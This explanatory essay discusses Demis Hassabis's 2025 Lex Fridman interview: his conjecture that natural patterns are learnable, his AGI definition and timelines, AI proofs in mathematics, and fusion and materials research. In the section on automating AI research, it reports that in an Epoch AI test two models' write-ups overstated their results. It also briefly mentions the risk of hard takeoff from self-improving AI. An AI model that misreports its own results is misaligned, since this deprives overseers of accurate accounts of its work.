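# Demis Hassabis on AGI near 2030 and radical abundance: Lex Fridman Podcast #475

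## The interview, and the conjecture that natural patterns can be learned

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who started out designing computer games and later earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when the podcaster Lex Fridman published an interview with him on 23 July 2025. On 5 August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) described this as a move from daily management toward strategy and science.

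Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* records a conversation of about two and a half hours, on topics from video games to consciousness. The argument that nature has structure ordinary computers can learn connects much of the discussion. A machine that learned broadly enough would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, at a consistent level. He gave a 50% chance of one by 2030. Such a system could help end the scarcity of energy and materials, which he calls radical abundance. It could also lead to catastrophe, a risk he called non-zero and declined to quantify.

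The claim that natural patterns can be learned comes first because the hopes for science depend on it. AGI might arrive even if large parts of nature can't be learned, but it would then be less useful to physicists and chemists.

### How a learned model guides a search

Go is a board game with about 10^170 possible positions, more than the number of atoms in the universe, so no program can list them all. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used neural networks to choose which positions to examine. DeepMind trained the networks on games, many of which the program played against itself, to estimate which moves were plausible in a position and which side was likely to win. During a match, the program looked ahead mainly along the plausible moves, estimated which side was likely to win in the positions they led to, and spent more time on the lines that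 looked good. It then played the move that this search rated best.

A Go player often has around 250 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead through all of them means checking about 10^24 sequences. If a model keeps only five candidates at each turn, about 10^7 sequences remain, which a computer can manage. But the search misses any good move outside those five, so its quality depends on how well the model chooses them.

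Proteins pose a similar problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) said a typical chain could take an estimated 10^300 shapes, yet real proteins fold within milliseconds. He infers that differences in energy between shapes guide the chain toward lower-energy ones, and that a network can learn this energy landscape from examples. The examples came from the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists had deposited about 170,000 structures over several decades. In a later conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis put the figure at about 150,000. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 on the system's own more confident predictions. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's average error in CASP, a biennial blind test of structure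 prediction, was less than the width of an atom.

The two systems are less alike than Hassabis's summary suggests. AlphaGo explored a branching tree of moves, while AlphaFold 2 refines a structure in repeated passes. Both also contain much human design. Hassabis called them hybrid systems in an interview that CMSWire published, and Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* describes AlphaFold 2 as a neural network embedded in classical symbolic machinery. The Nobel lecture mentions evolutionary and physical constraints that the team built into the architecture. AlphaFold is therefore evidence for what learning can do when experts have already supplied part of the answer.

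Hassabis looks for three features before taking on a problem: a huge space of combinations, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. These are sensible conditions for choosing a project, but the conjecture he built on the results has no such conditions.

### The conjecture and the argument from survival

At the end of his Nobel lecture, Hassabis proposed that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern "that can be generated or found in nature". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary, non-quantum computer, as neural networks do. He told Fridman he had meant to be a little provocative.

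His reason is a broad version of natural selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and repeated gravitational encounters shaped the orbits of planets. Whatever survives such a process is not random, so it should contain a pattern that a network can recover. He said that factoring large numbers probably falls outside the conjecture, unless numbers contain patterns that nobody has found, and might need a quantum computer. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to unrelated outcomes, could also be hard to model. On other occasions he has gone further. Walczak's *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability* quotes him as speculating that "maybe in the universe everything is computationally tractable".

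Cryptography shows why the argument needs selection. A pseudorandom function takes a short secret key k and an input x and quickly computes an output F_k(x). By definition, no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that can request outputs for inputs of its choice, can tell F_k from a truly random function with more than a negligible advantage. An efficient learner that predicted the output for a new input noticeably better than chance could tell them apart, so no such learner exists. Since a laptop computing F_k is a physical object, the conjecture taken literally fails if pseudorandom functions exist.

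Most cryptographers believe that they do, though nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. AI companies are rumoured to hold unpublished results in cryptography, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as "virtually certain" of it. A fast classical method for factoring would remove one of Hassabis's exceptions, but nobody has published such a method.

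Hassabis can exclude the laptop from his conjecture because it is man-made. His argument then depends entirely on selection, which explains the protein case well. In the HP model, a much-studied simplification of protein folding, each amino acid is either water-repelling or not, the chain lies on a grid, and the task is to bring as many water-repelling units as possible into contact. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that this task is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm solves every case unless P equals NP. Cells do not have to solve every case. A protein that could not find its shape in reasonable time would be useless to the organism, and evolution would tend to eliminate it. Evolution also leaves evidence of a protein's shape. Related species carry variants of the same protein, and positions that touch in the folded shape often change together, which AlphaFold 2 exploits by comparing the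 variants' sequences.

The other examples give weaker support. A mountain's survival shows that its rock resists weathering, but much of its exact shape comes from accidents that left no record. Planetary orbits are predictable for a very long time, but the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that the inner solar system is chaotic, with small errors growing about threefold every five million years. Selection can also favour unpredictability, as in prey that dodge erratically. Survival makes it likely that some features of a system are regular, but these may not include the one a scientist wants to predict.

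Quantum physics raises a separate difficulty. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* examines a claim worded almost exactly like Hassabis's and concedes a surprising amount to it. Quantum devices can already produce random samples that classical computers cannot reproduce, but those samples look featureless and no experiment can check a prediction of them, so they give a classical model no pattern to learn. For unsolved problems in chemistry, such as the electronic structure of the molecule that bacteria use to fix nitrogen, the main obstacle may be a shortage of training data, which a quantum computer could generate for a classical network to learn from.

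In the essay, the real threat comes from signals that a quantum process produces efficiently, that a quantum computer can verify, and that are hard to compute classically for typical settings of the system. A classical learner might fail on such signals even with training data. Google has demonstrated one on a quantum chip, in measurements related to how disturbances spread through random circuits. No one knows how often similar signals occur outside a laboratory. Theorists have also constructed artificial cases, and *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023) gives some in which the classical difficulty lies more in learning the function than in evaluating it.

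In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis responds by questioning whether current quantum theory is complete. He suspects that there is a simpler description that classical computers could handle. The conjecture then depends partly on new physics, and AlphaFold's record does little to show whether that physics exists.

### Precomputation and P versus NP

Hassabis connects this to the open question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. In his Nobel lecture, he suggested that the success of classical systems might have implications for "P=NP". By 2026 he was more careful. He told Manyika that he suspects the classes differ, but that a large amount of computation in advance seems to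 let networks answer some very complex questions "approximately optimally" in polynomial time.

He added that theorists do not normally consider computation done in advance. In fact they have a standard class for it, called P/poly. For each input length n, an algorithm in this class receives an "advice" string whose length is polynomial in n. Preparing the advice may take any amount of computation. A trained network of moderate size fits this description. In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if such advice were enough to solve all NP problems, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard classes built on NP, and most theorists expect it to be infinite. So even unlimited training probably cannot produce a compact network that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest in NP. If it could,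 P = NP would still not follow, because finding the right network might take exponential time.

AlphaGo and AlphaFold do not test this, because they give good answers to typical inputs of limited size, while P versus NP concerns exact answers to all inputs as their size grows without bound.

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026, although AI had settled several related questions. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem in NP needs exponential time. He raised it to 96% when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, on 23 November.

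That theorem compares two functions of a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute. Anthropic's model proved that the permanent of an n-by-n table needs circuits of size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial. But these circuits can only add and multiply, and may be far weaker than general computers, so the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), considers P versus NP still far out of reach. He repeated in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that readers should not expect AI to settle it soon, while Aaronson declines to guess.

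Fortnow's judgment about timing deserves some skepticism. In June he described a "huge chasm" between the problems AI was then solving and the Clay Millennium problems, and in November AI proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis. His technical reason, that nobody has a method for ruling out all possible polynomial-time algorithms, is harder to dismiss. The same June post, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), also argues that AI is delivering most of the practical benefits of P = NP while cryptographic codes stay secure. That suits Hassabis's conjecture, since it requires only that the problems people care about are easier than the hardest ones.

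The conjecture is hard to state precisely. Fridman suggested a new complexity class of "learnable natural systems", and Hassabis replied that he was working on something like this with a few colleagues in his spare time. The later conversation with Manyika restates the conjecture but does not define such a class. Unless "natural" is defined independently of learnability, a defender can always dismiss a system that can't be learned as unnatural, which makes the conjecture more of a research programme than a testable claim.

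### Systems with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software designer, doubts that learning can generally replace step-by-step computation. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he treats every natural process as a computation and calls many of them computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what happens after a million steps is to carry out the equivalent of a million steps. Science succeeds by finding "pockets" of reducibility, where a shortcut exists. On this view, AI may find more of these pockets but cannot create shortcuts elsewhere.

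Wolfram tried this out on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step according to a simple rule about their neighbours. He trained a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. The network mostly got simple patterns right. Its predictions of complicated ones were often roughly right but wrong in detail, and small errors made everything after them worse. The experiment illustrates irreducibility but doesn't prove that no network could succeed, since it tested one modest network and a larger one might do better.

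Fridman raised cellular automata, and Hassabis placed them "right on the boundary". He thought most could probably be modelled because simulating them forward would be efficient enough.

This reply is correct, but it concedes most of Wolfram's point, because the two men mean different things by efficiency. Hassabis counts a model as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, as step-by-step simulation of an automaton does. Wolfram is asking for a way to reach the answer sooner than the system does. Forward simulation also requires knowing the rule and the starting state. An observer can work out a simple automaton's rule from a few rows of cells, but for a living cell or an ocean, the rules are only partly known and most of the starting state is unobserved.

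### Learning physics by watching

Hassabis's favourite recent evidence was Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator. He had once written physics engines for games by hand and knew how laborious it was to make liquids and light look realistic. Veo 3 could do both after training on video. Hassabis said that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a system to need a body, or at least simulated actions, to learn this, but passive observation now seemed to be enough. He compared Veo 3's understanding to a child's intuitive physics, not to a doctoral student's knowledge of equations.

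Hassabis judged the clips by how they look, "at least at a glance". A stricter test compares a generated video with what really happened. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp, Swersky and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical scenes, such as colliding objects and spreading liquids, twice each from three angles. They gave video models the opening of a clip and compared the generated continuation with the real one. On their Physics-IQ scale, 100% means that a model's video differs from reality no more than two real takes differ from each other. The best model scored below 30%, and models that made more realistic-looking videos were not better at physics, which undermines judging physics by eye. These models predate Veo 3, so the result is weak evidence of how well Veo 3 would do.

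A second study bears on the word "discovered" in the conjecture, because it found that a network can learn to continue orbits without learning what causes them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately, then trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have done this easily. But the forces this network produced fitted no sensible law, and the best-fitting equation changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

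Aaronson described the general problem in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The standard theory of learning assumes that the test cases resemble the training cases. But scientific explanations are valuable because they hold in situations unlike any yet observed, and he called finding a mathematical theory of that kind of learning an outstanding open problem. The conjecture's phrase "discovered and modeled" covers both kinds of learning, but the evidence for modelling is much better.

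Hassabis expected the next step to be video that a user can enter and move around in. He saw this as leading toward a world model, a learned simulation of how physical things behave. DeepMind announced such a system, Genie 3, two weeks after the interview. Interactive worlds allow harder tests than finished clips because a user can push an object, or look away and come back to see whether it is still there.

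### Weather, where forecasts meet the facts

Weather is a better test than video because every forecast can be compared with the actual weather within days. It also meets all three of Hassabis's conditions, with decades of observations and an obvious measure of error. He mentioned it to Fridman as an example of fluid dynamics, which has traditionally taken a great deal of computing power to simulate.

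In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis listed state-of-the-art weather forecasting among the achievements of AI in science, citing a model that Lam and colleagues at DeepMind published in Science in 2023. The model learned from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the most recent ones, and it forecasts further ahead by using its own predictions as input. In 2025, Price and colleagues published a model in Nature that gives probabilities for a range of outcomes. Some features of the weather remain harder to predict than others. Over the decades, forecasts of hurricanes' paths have improved faster than forecasts of their strength, because large-scale winds steer a storm, while its strength depends heavily on small-scale processes near its centre that are harder to observe.

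Chaos still limits how far ahead a model can forecast. If a small error e in the starting measurements grows exponentially at rate λ, a forecast becomes useless, at some error E, after a time of about (1/λ) ln(E/e). Because of the logarithm, even much better measurements extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error adds two days, and cutting it tenfold adds less than a week. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster, so the gains shrink, and meteorologists generally put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at around two weeks. A learned model can approach that limit with much less computation than a conventional simulation. Beyond it, a model can still learn how many storms a season tends to bring, but it can't predict where a particular storm will make landfall.

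## AGI by 2030, as he defines it and would test it

Fridman credited Hassabis with predicting AGI by 2030, and Hassabis replied with the more cautious 50%, which he applied to the next five years.

If the chance p that AGI arrives in any given year is constant, the estimate implies that p is about 13%, because the chance of five years without AGI, (1 − p)^5, must equal one half. No system had met Hassabis's definition by December 2026, when about four years of the period remained. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would then be 1 − 0.87^4, or about 43%. This figure does not account for AI progress since the estimate.

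### The definition and the tests

Hassabis's definition of AGI requires consistency across all human cognitive abilities, which he calls a high bar. He described the systems of 2025 as jagged, very good at some things and badly flawed at others, and said they lacked true invention. He also expects AGI to need a world model.

To check consistency, Hassabis would run a system through tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do. If testers drew 20,000 tasks at random and the system failed none, they could be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about one in 6,700 tasks of that kind. But such a list covers only what its designers thought of, and developers can train for it. Hassabis seems to share this worry. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he regards high scores on fixed tests of science, mathematics and coding as narrow optimisation.

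He would also give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw in the system. This test is harder to prepare for, because the experts can follow up any weakness they notice. Fridman objected that they would soon take the system's strengths for granted and focus on some flaw, and that people have obvious flaws too. A fair version would put capable humans through the same questioning. Even then, two months is too short to show whether a system can learn a job over a year.

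Hassabis also wants to see invention, which neither test measures. He calls such achievements lighthouse moments, and his model is Move 37. In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play in such a position. Its own network estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Commentators first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The move was original, and the win was a clear sign that it was good, but people had supplied the rules and the definition of winning.

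Hassabis proposed two tests that leave more to the system. One is to give it everything written up to 1900 and see whether it arrives at special and general relativity, as Einstein did in 1905 and 1915. If no later text had leaked into the training data, success would be strong evidence of invention. The testers, who know the answer, would still have to avoid giving it away with a leading question. A system that produced ten thousand theories, one of them correct, would also have to pick out the right one.

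Failing the test would show less than passing it, because almost every physicist alive in 1900 failed to discover special relativity too. A model might also fail because there is too little old text to train it on. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on 80 billion tokens, or word fragments, of historical text, while large modern models learn from tens of trillions. The researchers built Ranke-4B for historical research, and its earliest cut-off is 1913, too late for a test on special relativity.

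The cut-off in Hassabis's own test has varied. 程 gives it as 1901, with Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, gives it as 1911, with general relativity alone as the target. A system with the later cut-off would have much less to discover, because by 1911 physicists had special relativity, Minkowski's geometry of spacetime and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Even so, Einstein needed four more years to complete general relativity.

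The other test is to invent a game as deep, beautiful and elegant as Go. Computers could measure part of the depth, for instance by counting the levels of skill between a beginner and the strongest player. Only people can judge the beauty, and that might take years of play.

Hassabis would want a system to pass several tests of this kind, in more than one field. Most people could not pass any of them, so his standard is the best that human brains have achieved, well above the ability of a typical worker.

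### Scaling, leaps and self-improvement

Hassabis gave 50/50 odds that scaling up existing methods would be enough to reach AGI without new breakthroughs. He said about half of DeepMind's resources went to new ideas. He used "scaling" to mean adding computing power at three stages: initial training on large amounts of data, later training that refines a model's behaviour, and reasoning before the model answers. He was not very worried about a shortage of human-written data, because he thought simulations could generate more data.

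AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, illustrates what Hassabis thought existing methods could and could not do. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the model then builds on the best programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. When the new method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger n-by-n matrices, the number of steps grows as n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for the old one.

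Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a broader trial with similar results, in which Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the relevant area could have found any one of the improvements in a few months, so the system's advantage was the range of problems it could work on.

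Hassabis called such gains incremental and contrasted them with the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use. He doubted that a system like AlphaEvolve could have invented it. He said such a system needs a specific goal, and that "make a better version of yourself" is too vague.

Fridman asked whether AlphaEvolve might lead to a program that improves itself. Hassabis saw no reason why the whole process couldn't eventually run without people, but he was not sure this was desirable, because it could lead to a hard takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that people have little time to react. This complicates his forecast, because automating AI research could be the fastest route to AGI but is also the one he has most doubts about.

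### Famous problems in mathematics

In July 2025 Hassabis said AI might "maybe eventually" solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second Millennium problem solved.

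In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, had already used AI to settle another old question, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, took longer. It is the conjecture that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x, so the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports a failed attempt in August. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. An AI proved a weaker version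 in October, and experts had worked through the proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's statement, which is the main first-hand account of who did what. The work started from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which proves an analogous result for polynomials in place of whole numbers. That argument depends on how many times a function vanishes at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge saw how two ideas might combine in a simplified setting and guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. To replace the missing ingredient, it suggested a chain of constructions called theta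 lifts, of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline of the advances begins with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November.

The proof is a library of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false one.

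The degree of autonomy varies from case to case. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of guiding Claude and the several hundred results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence of independent research than the problem's fame suggests, although Claude contributed central ideas.

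It also falls short of another hope Hassabis described to Fridman, that an AI's discovery would not be totally mysterious to the best scientists. He said a chess champion can explain a brilliant move to a weaker player, and he counted explaining things simply as part of intelligence. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge said he could not produce a readable one. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, but until they do, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without really understanding why.

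### Whether AI can pose the questions

These results don't test Hassabis's main doubt, because people had posed all of the problems. He thinks coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than proving one. In his account, a good conjecture divides the possibilities roughly in half, so researchers learn something important whether it turns out true or false. It also has to be within reach of current methods. He said that the systems of 2025 clearly could not produce a conjecture that a mathematician like Terence Tao would find deep.

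Computers have posed conjectures that experts valued. In the 1980s a program called Graffiti generated statements about networks of points and lines, and in 1988 the mathematician Fan Chung published a proof of one of them, which relates the average distance between points to the largest set of points with no direct links between them. In 2021 DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others. Mathematicians examined which properties the network relied on, then formulated a conjecture, corrected it and proved it. In both cases people decided what was interesting, and neither result has been nearly as influential as the Riemann hypothesis.

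Proving may have advanced faster because Lean can check even an enormous proof within a day or so, which lets a developer automatically reward a model for getting one right. The value of a conjecture emerges over years, from what other mathematicians do with it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to anything that can definitely be tested, including improvements to AI itself.

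However, posing conjectures and proving them are less separate than Hassabis suggests. A long proof requires many intermediate claims that nobody has stated before, and someone has to guess which are true and useful. Claude's chain of theta lifts was a guess of this kind. The Riemann proof suggests that AI can invent good questions while working toward a goal that people have set. There is still little evidence that AI can choose the goal itself.

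### How jagged the systems still are

Benchmark results from late 2026 show that AI has become less jagged, though it is still far from consistent. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve every environment while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This is remarkable progress for eight months, but a person's score would probably not depend so heavily on how the test was presented. This sort of dependence is part of what Hassabis means by inconsistency.

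The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 thus fell short on more than half of the projects, even though AI was by then proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

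*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, bears most directly on self-improvement. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method and still did not fully solve the task. One problem can't settle the matter, and models are improving quickly, but the result fits Hassabis's view that AI was better at refining methods than at making leaps.

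In April 2026, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and reasoning as remaining gaps, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). Unlike a person, who learns from an experience and applies the lesson elsewhere, a language model does not normally update its knowledge as it works. If scaling closes these gaps, the first half of his 50/50 estimate will look right. Continual learning seems the most likely to need a new idea, since it would change how models learn and not just how much.

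### A forecast that moved closer

Hassabis has since revised his forecast several times. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) and 24matins together give the following sequence.

| Date | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 50% chance within five years | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 24matins |
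| April 2026 | Very good chance within five years | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | 2030, possibly sooner | 24matins |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Kanchwala |

He gave the last figure to the Wall Street Journal's magazine and added, "It's soon. I'm updating nearer and nearer." Between December 2025 and October 2026, the early end of his range moved from late 2030 to late 2028, and the late end from 2035 to 2029.

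He gave no probability for the new range, so it is hard to compare with the original 50%. If he meant an even chance within two and a half years, the constant-rate calculation gives about 24% a year and 69% by the end of 2030. If he meant that AGI will almost certainly arrive in that period, the chance by the end of 2030 is close to 100%. According to 24matins, he acknowledged in May that he was using a more urgent tone to make governments, economists and the public take the prospect seriously. Some of the change may therefore be in how he talks about AGI, though progress in AI agents also seems to have persuaded him.

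Other forecasters have been surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. That date is close to Hassabis's, and Patel's standard is also very high, though it does not require a discovery on the scale of relativity.

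The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. That date conflicts less with Hassabis's than it seems to, because Hassabis's definition covers only cognition, while full automation, if it includes physical work, also requires many capable robots. A system could meet Hassabis's definition in 2029 and leave much of the economy unautomated for another decade. But Erdil's 20% estimate does conflict with Hassabis's forecast, because it concerns cognitive ability over nearly the same period as Hassabis's two to three years. Patel's argument from mathematics is strongest for work that a computer can score quickly and cheaply. A training method can be scored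 too, but each trial takes time and money, and Epoch's two models got only a small part of the way.

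## From scientific breakthroughs to radical abundance

Hassabis wants AGI above all as a tool for science, and he chooses scientific problems partly by how much else their solutions would make possible. In his conversation with Manyika, he pictures knowledge as a tree and calls some problems root nodes, because solving one opens up new branches of research. His examples include protein folding, fusion and materials design. He didn't use the phrase "root node" with Fridman, but he argued similarly that nearly free energy would ease shortages of water, materials and even land.

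### What AlphaFold opened up

Protein folding is the best test of the idea, because other scientists have had years to use the result. In one year, DeepMind predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins and put them in a free database. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis said more than two million researchers in 190 countries had used AlphaFold.

Two of the uses he listed show how predicted protein shapes save work. The nuclear pore complex is a gate of roughly a thousand protein molecules that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Microscopes gave only blurred images of the whole gate, and researchers worked out much of its structure by fitting predicted shapes of the parts into those images. Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used AlphaFold to look for partners of the proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. AlphaFold predicted a cluster of three proteins, and experiments in fish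 and mice supported the prediction.

Other groups on his list work on enzymes that digest plastic, on antibiotic resistance and on diseases that drug companies neglect. Finding a protein's shape is only one of several obstacles to solving these problems. An enzyme that breaks down plastic also has to survive in an industrial tank, and recycled plastic has to compete with cheap new plastic. The number of users shows that AlphaFold is a very good research tool, but it is a poor measure of how much plastic or disease AlphaFold has removed.

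### Fusion and new materials

Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would bet on fusion and solar power as the main energy sources in 20 to 40 years. He thought that within five years AI could help materially with better solar panels, better batteries and room-temperature superconductors. DeepMind was already working on fusion.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine whose magnets hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, at around 100 million degrees. The plasma is unstable, so the magnets need constant adjustment. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published a controller that had learned to do this in a simulator and then ran a real tokamak, adjusting 19 magnetic coils to hold the plasma in shapes that physicists had chosen. In October 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building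 a tokamak called SPARC. DeepMind's plasma simulator lets the company simulate many runs in advance, and search programs look for settings that give the most power within the machine's limits.

In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for the company in August 2026, Shankland (2026) said that SPARC would start operating in the coming months. Its main goal is a Q above 1, where Q is the energy released by fusion divided by the energy used to heat the plasma. CFS designed SPARC to exceed 10. So far only the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, has passed 1. In December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, which shows why a power station needs a Q far above 1.

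CFS raised another $1 billion in July (Proctor, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, 2026) and has applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s (Tyler August, *Less Than 10 Years?*, 2026). TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) is more sceptical about the industry's timetables, which include Helion's plan to supply Microsoft by 2028. According to Shankland, experts who reviewed the early plans for SPARC worried mainly about the magnets, and CFS spent years building and testing prototypes. Better control software wouldn't have solved that problem, so AI may not decide whether fusion companies meet their timetables.

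Fusion would provide the "almost free" energy Hassabis describes only if the plants were very cheap to build. The fuel would cost very little, but people would still have to pay for the plant, just as they pay for solar panels and loans even though sunlight is free. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant costs $5,000 per kilowatt of capacity, runs 90% of the time and repays its cost over 30 years at 7% interest. The repayments come to about $400 a year per kilowatt, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, before staff and repairs. That is roughly the wholesale price of electricity in the United States today.

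In materials science, DeepMind's GNoME uses AI to find candidate crystals. Kohli, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, includes it among the breakthroughs on "root node" bottlenecks. GNoME's network estimates the energy of possible crystals, and a slower physics calculation checks the promising ones. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same ingredients would have lower energy. In 2023, DeepMind reported 2.2 million new structures, about 380,000 of them stable.

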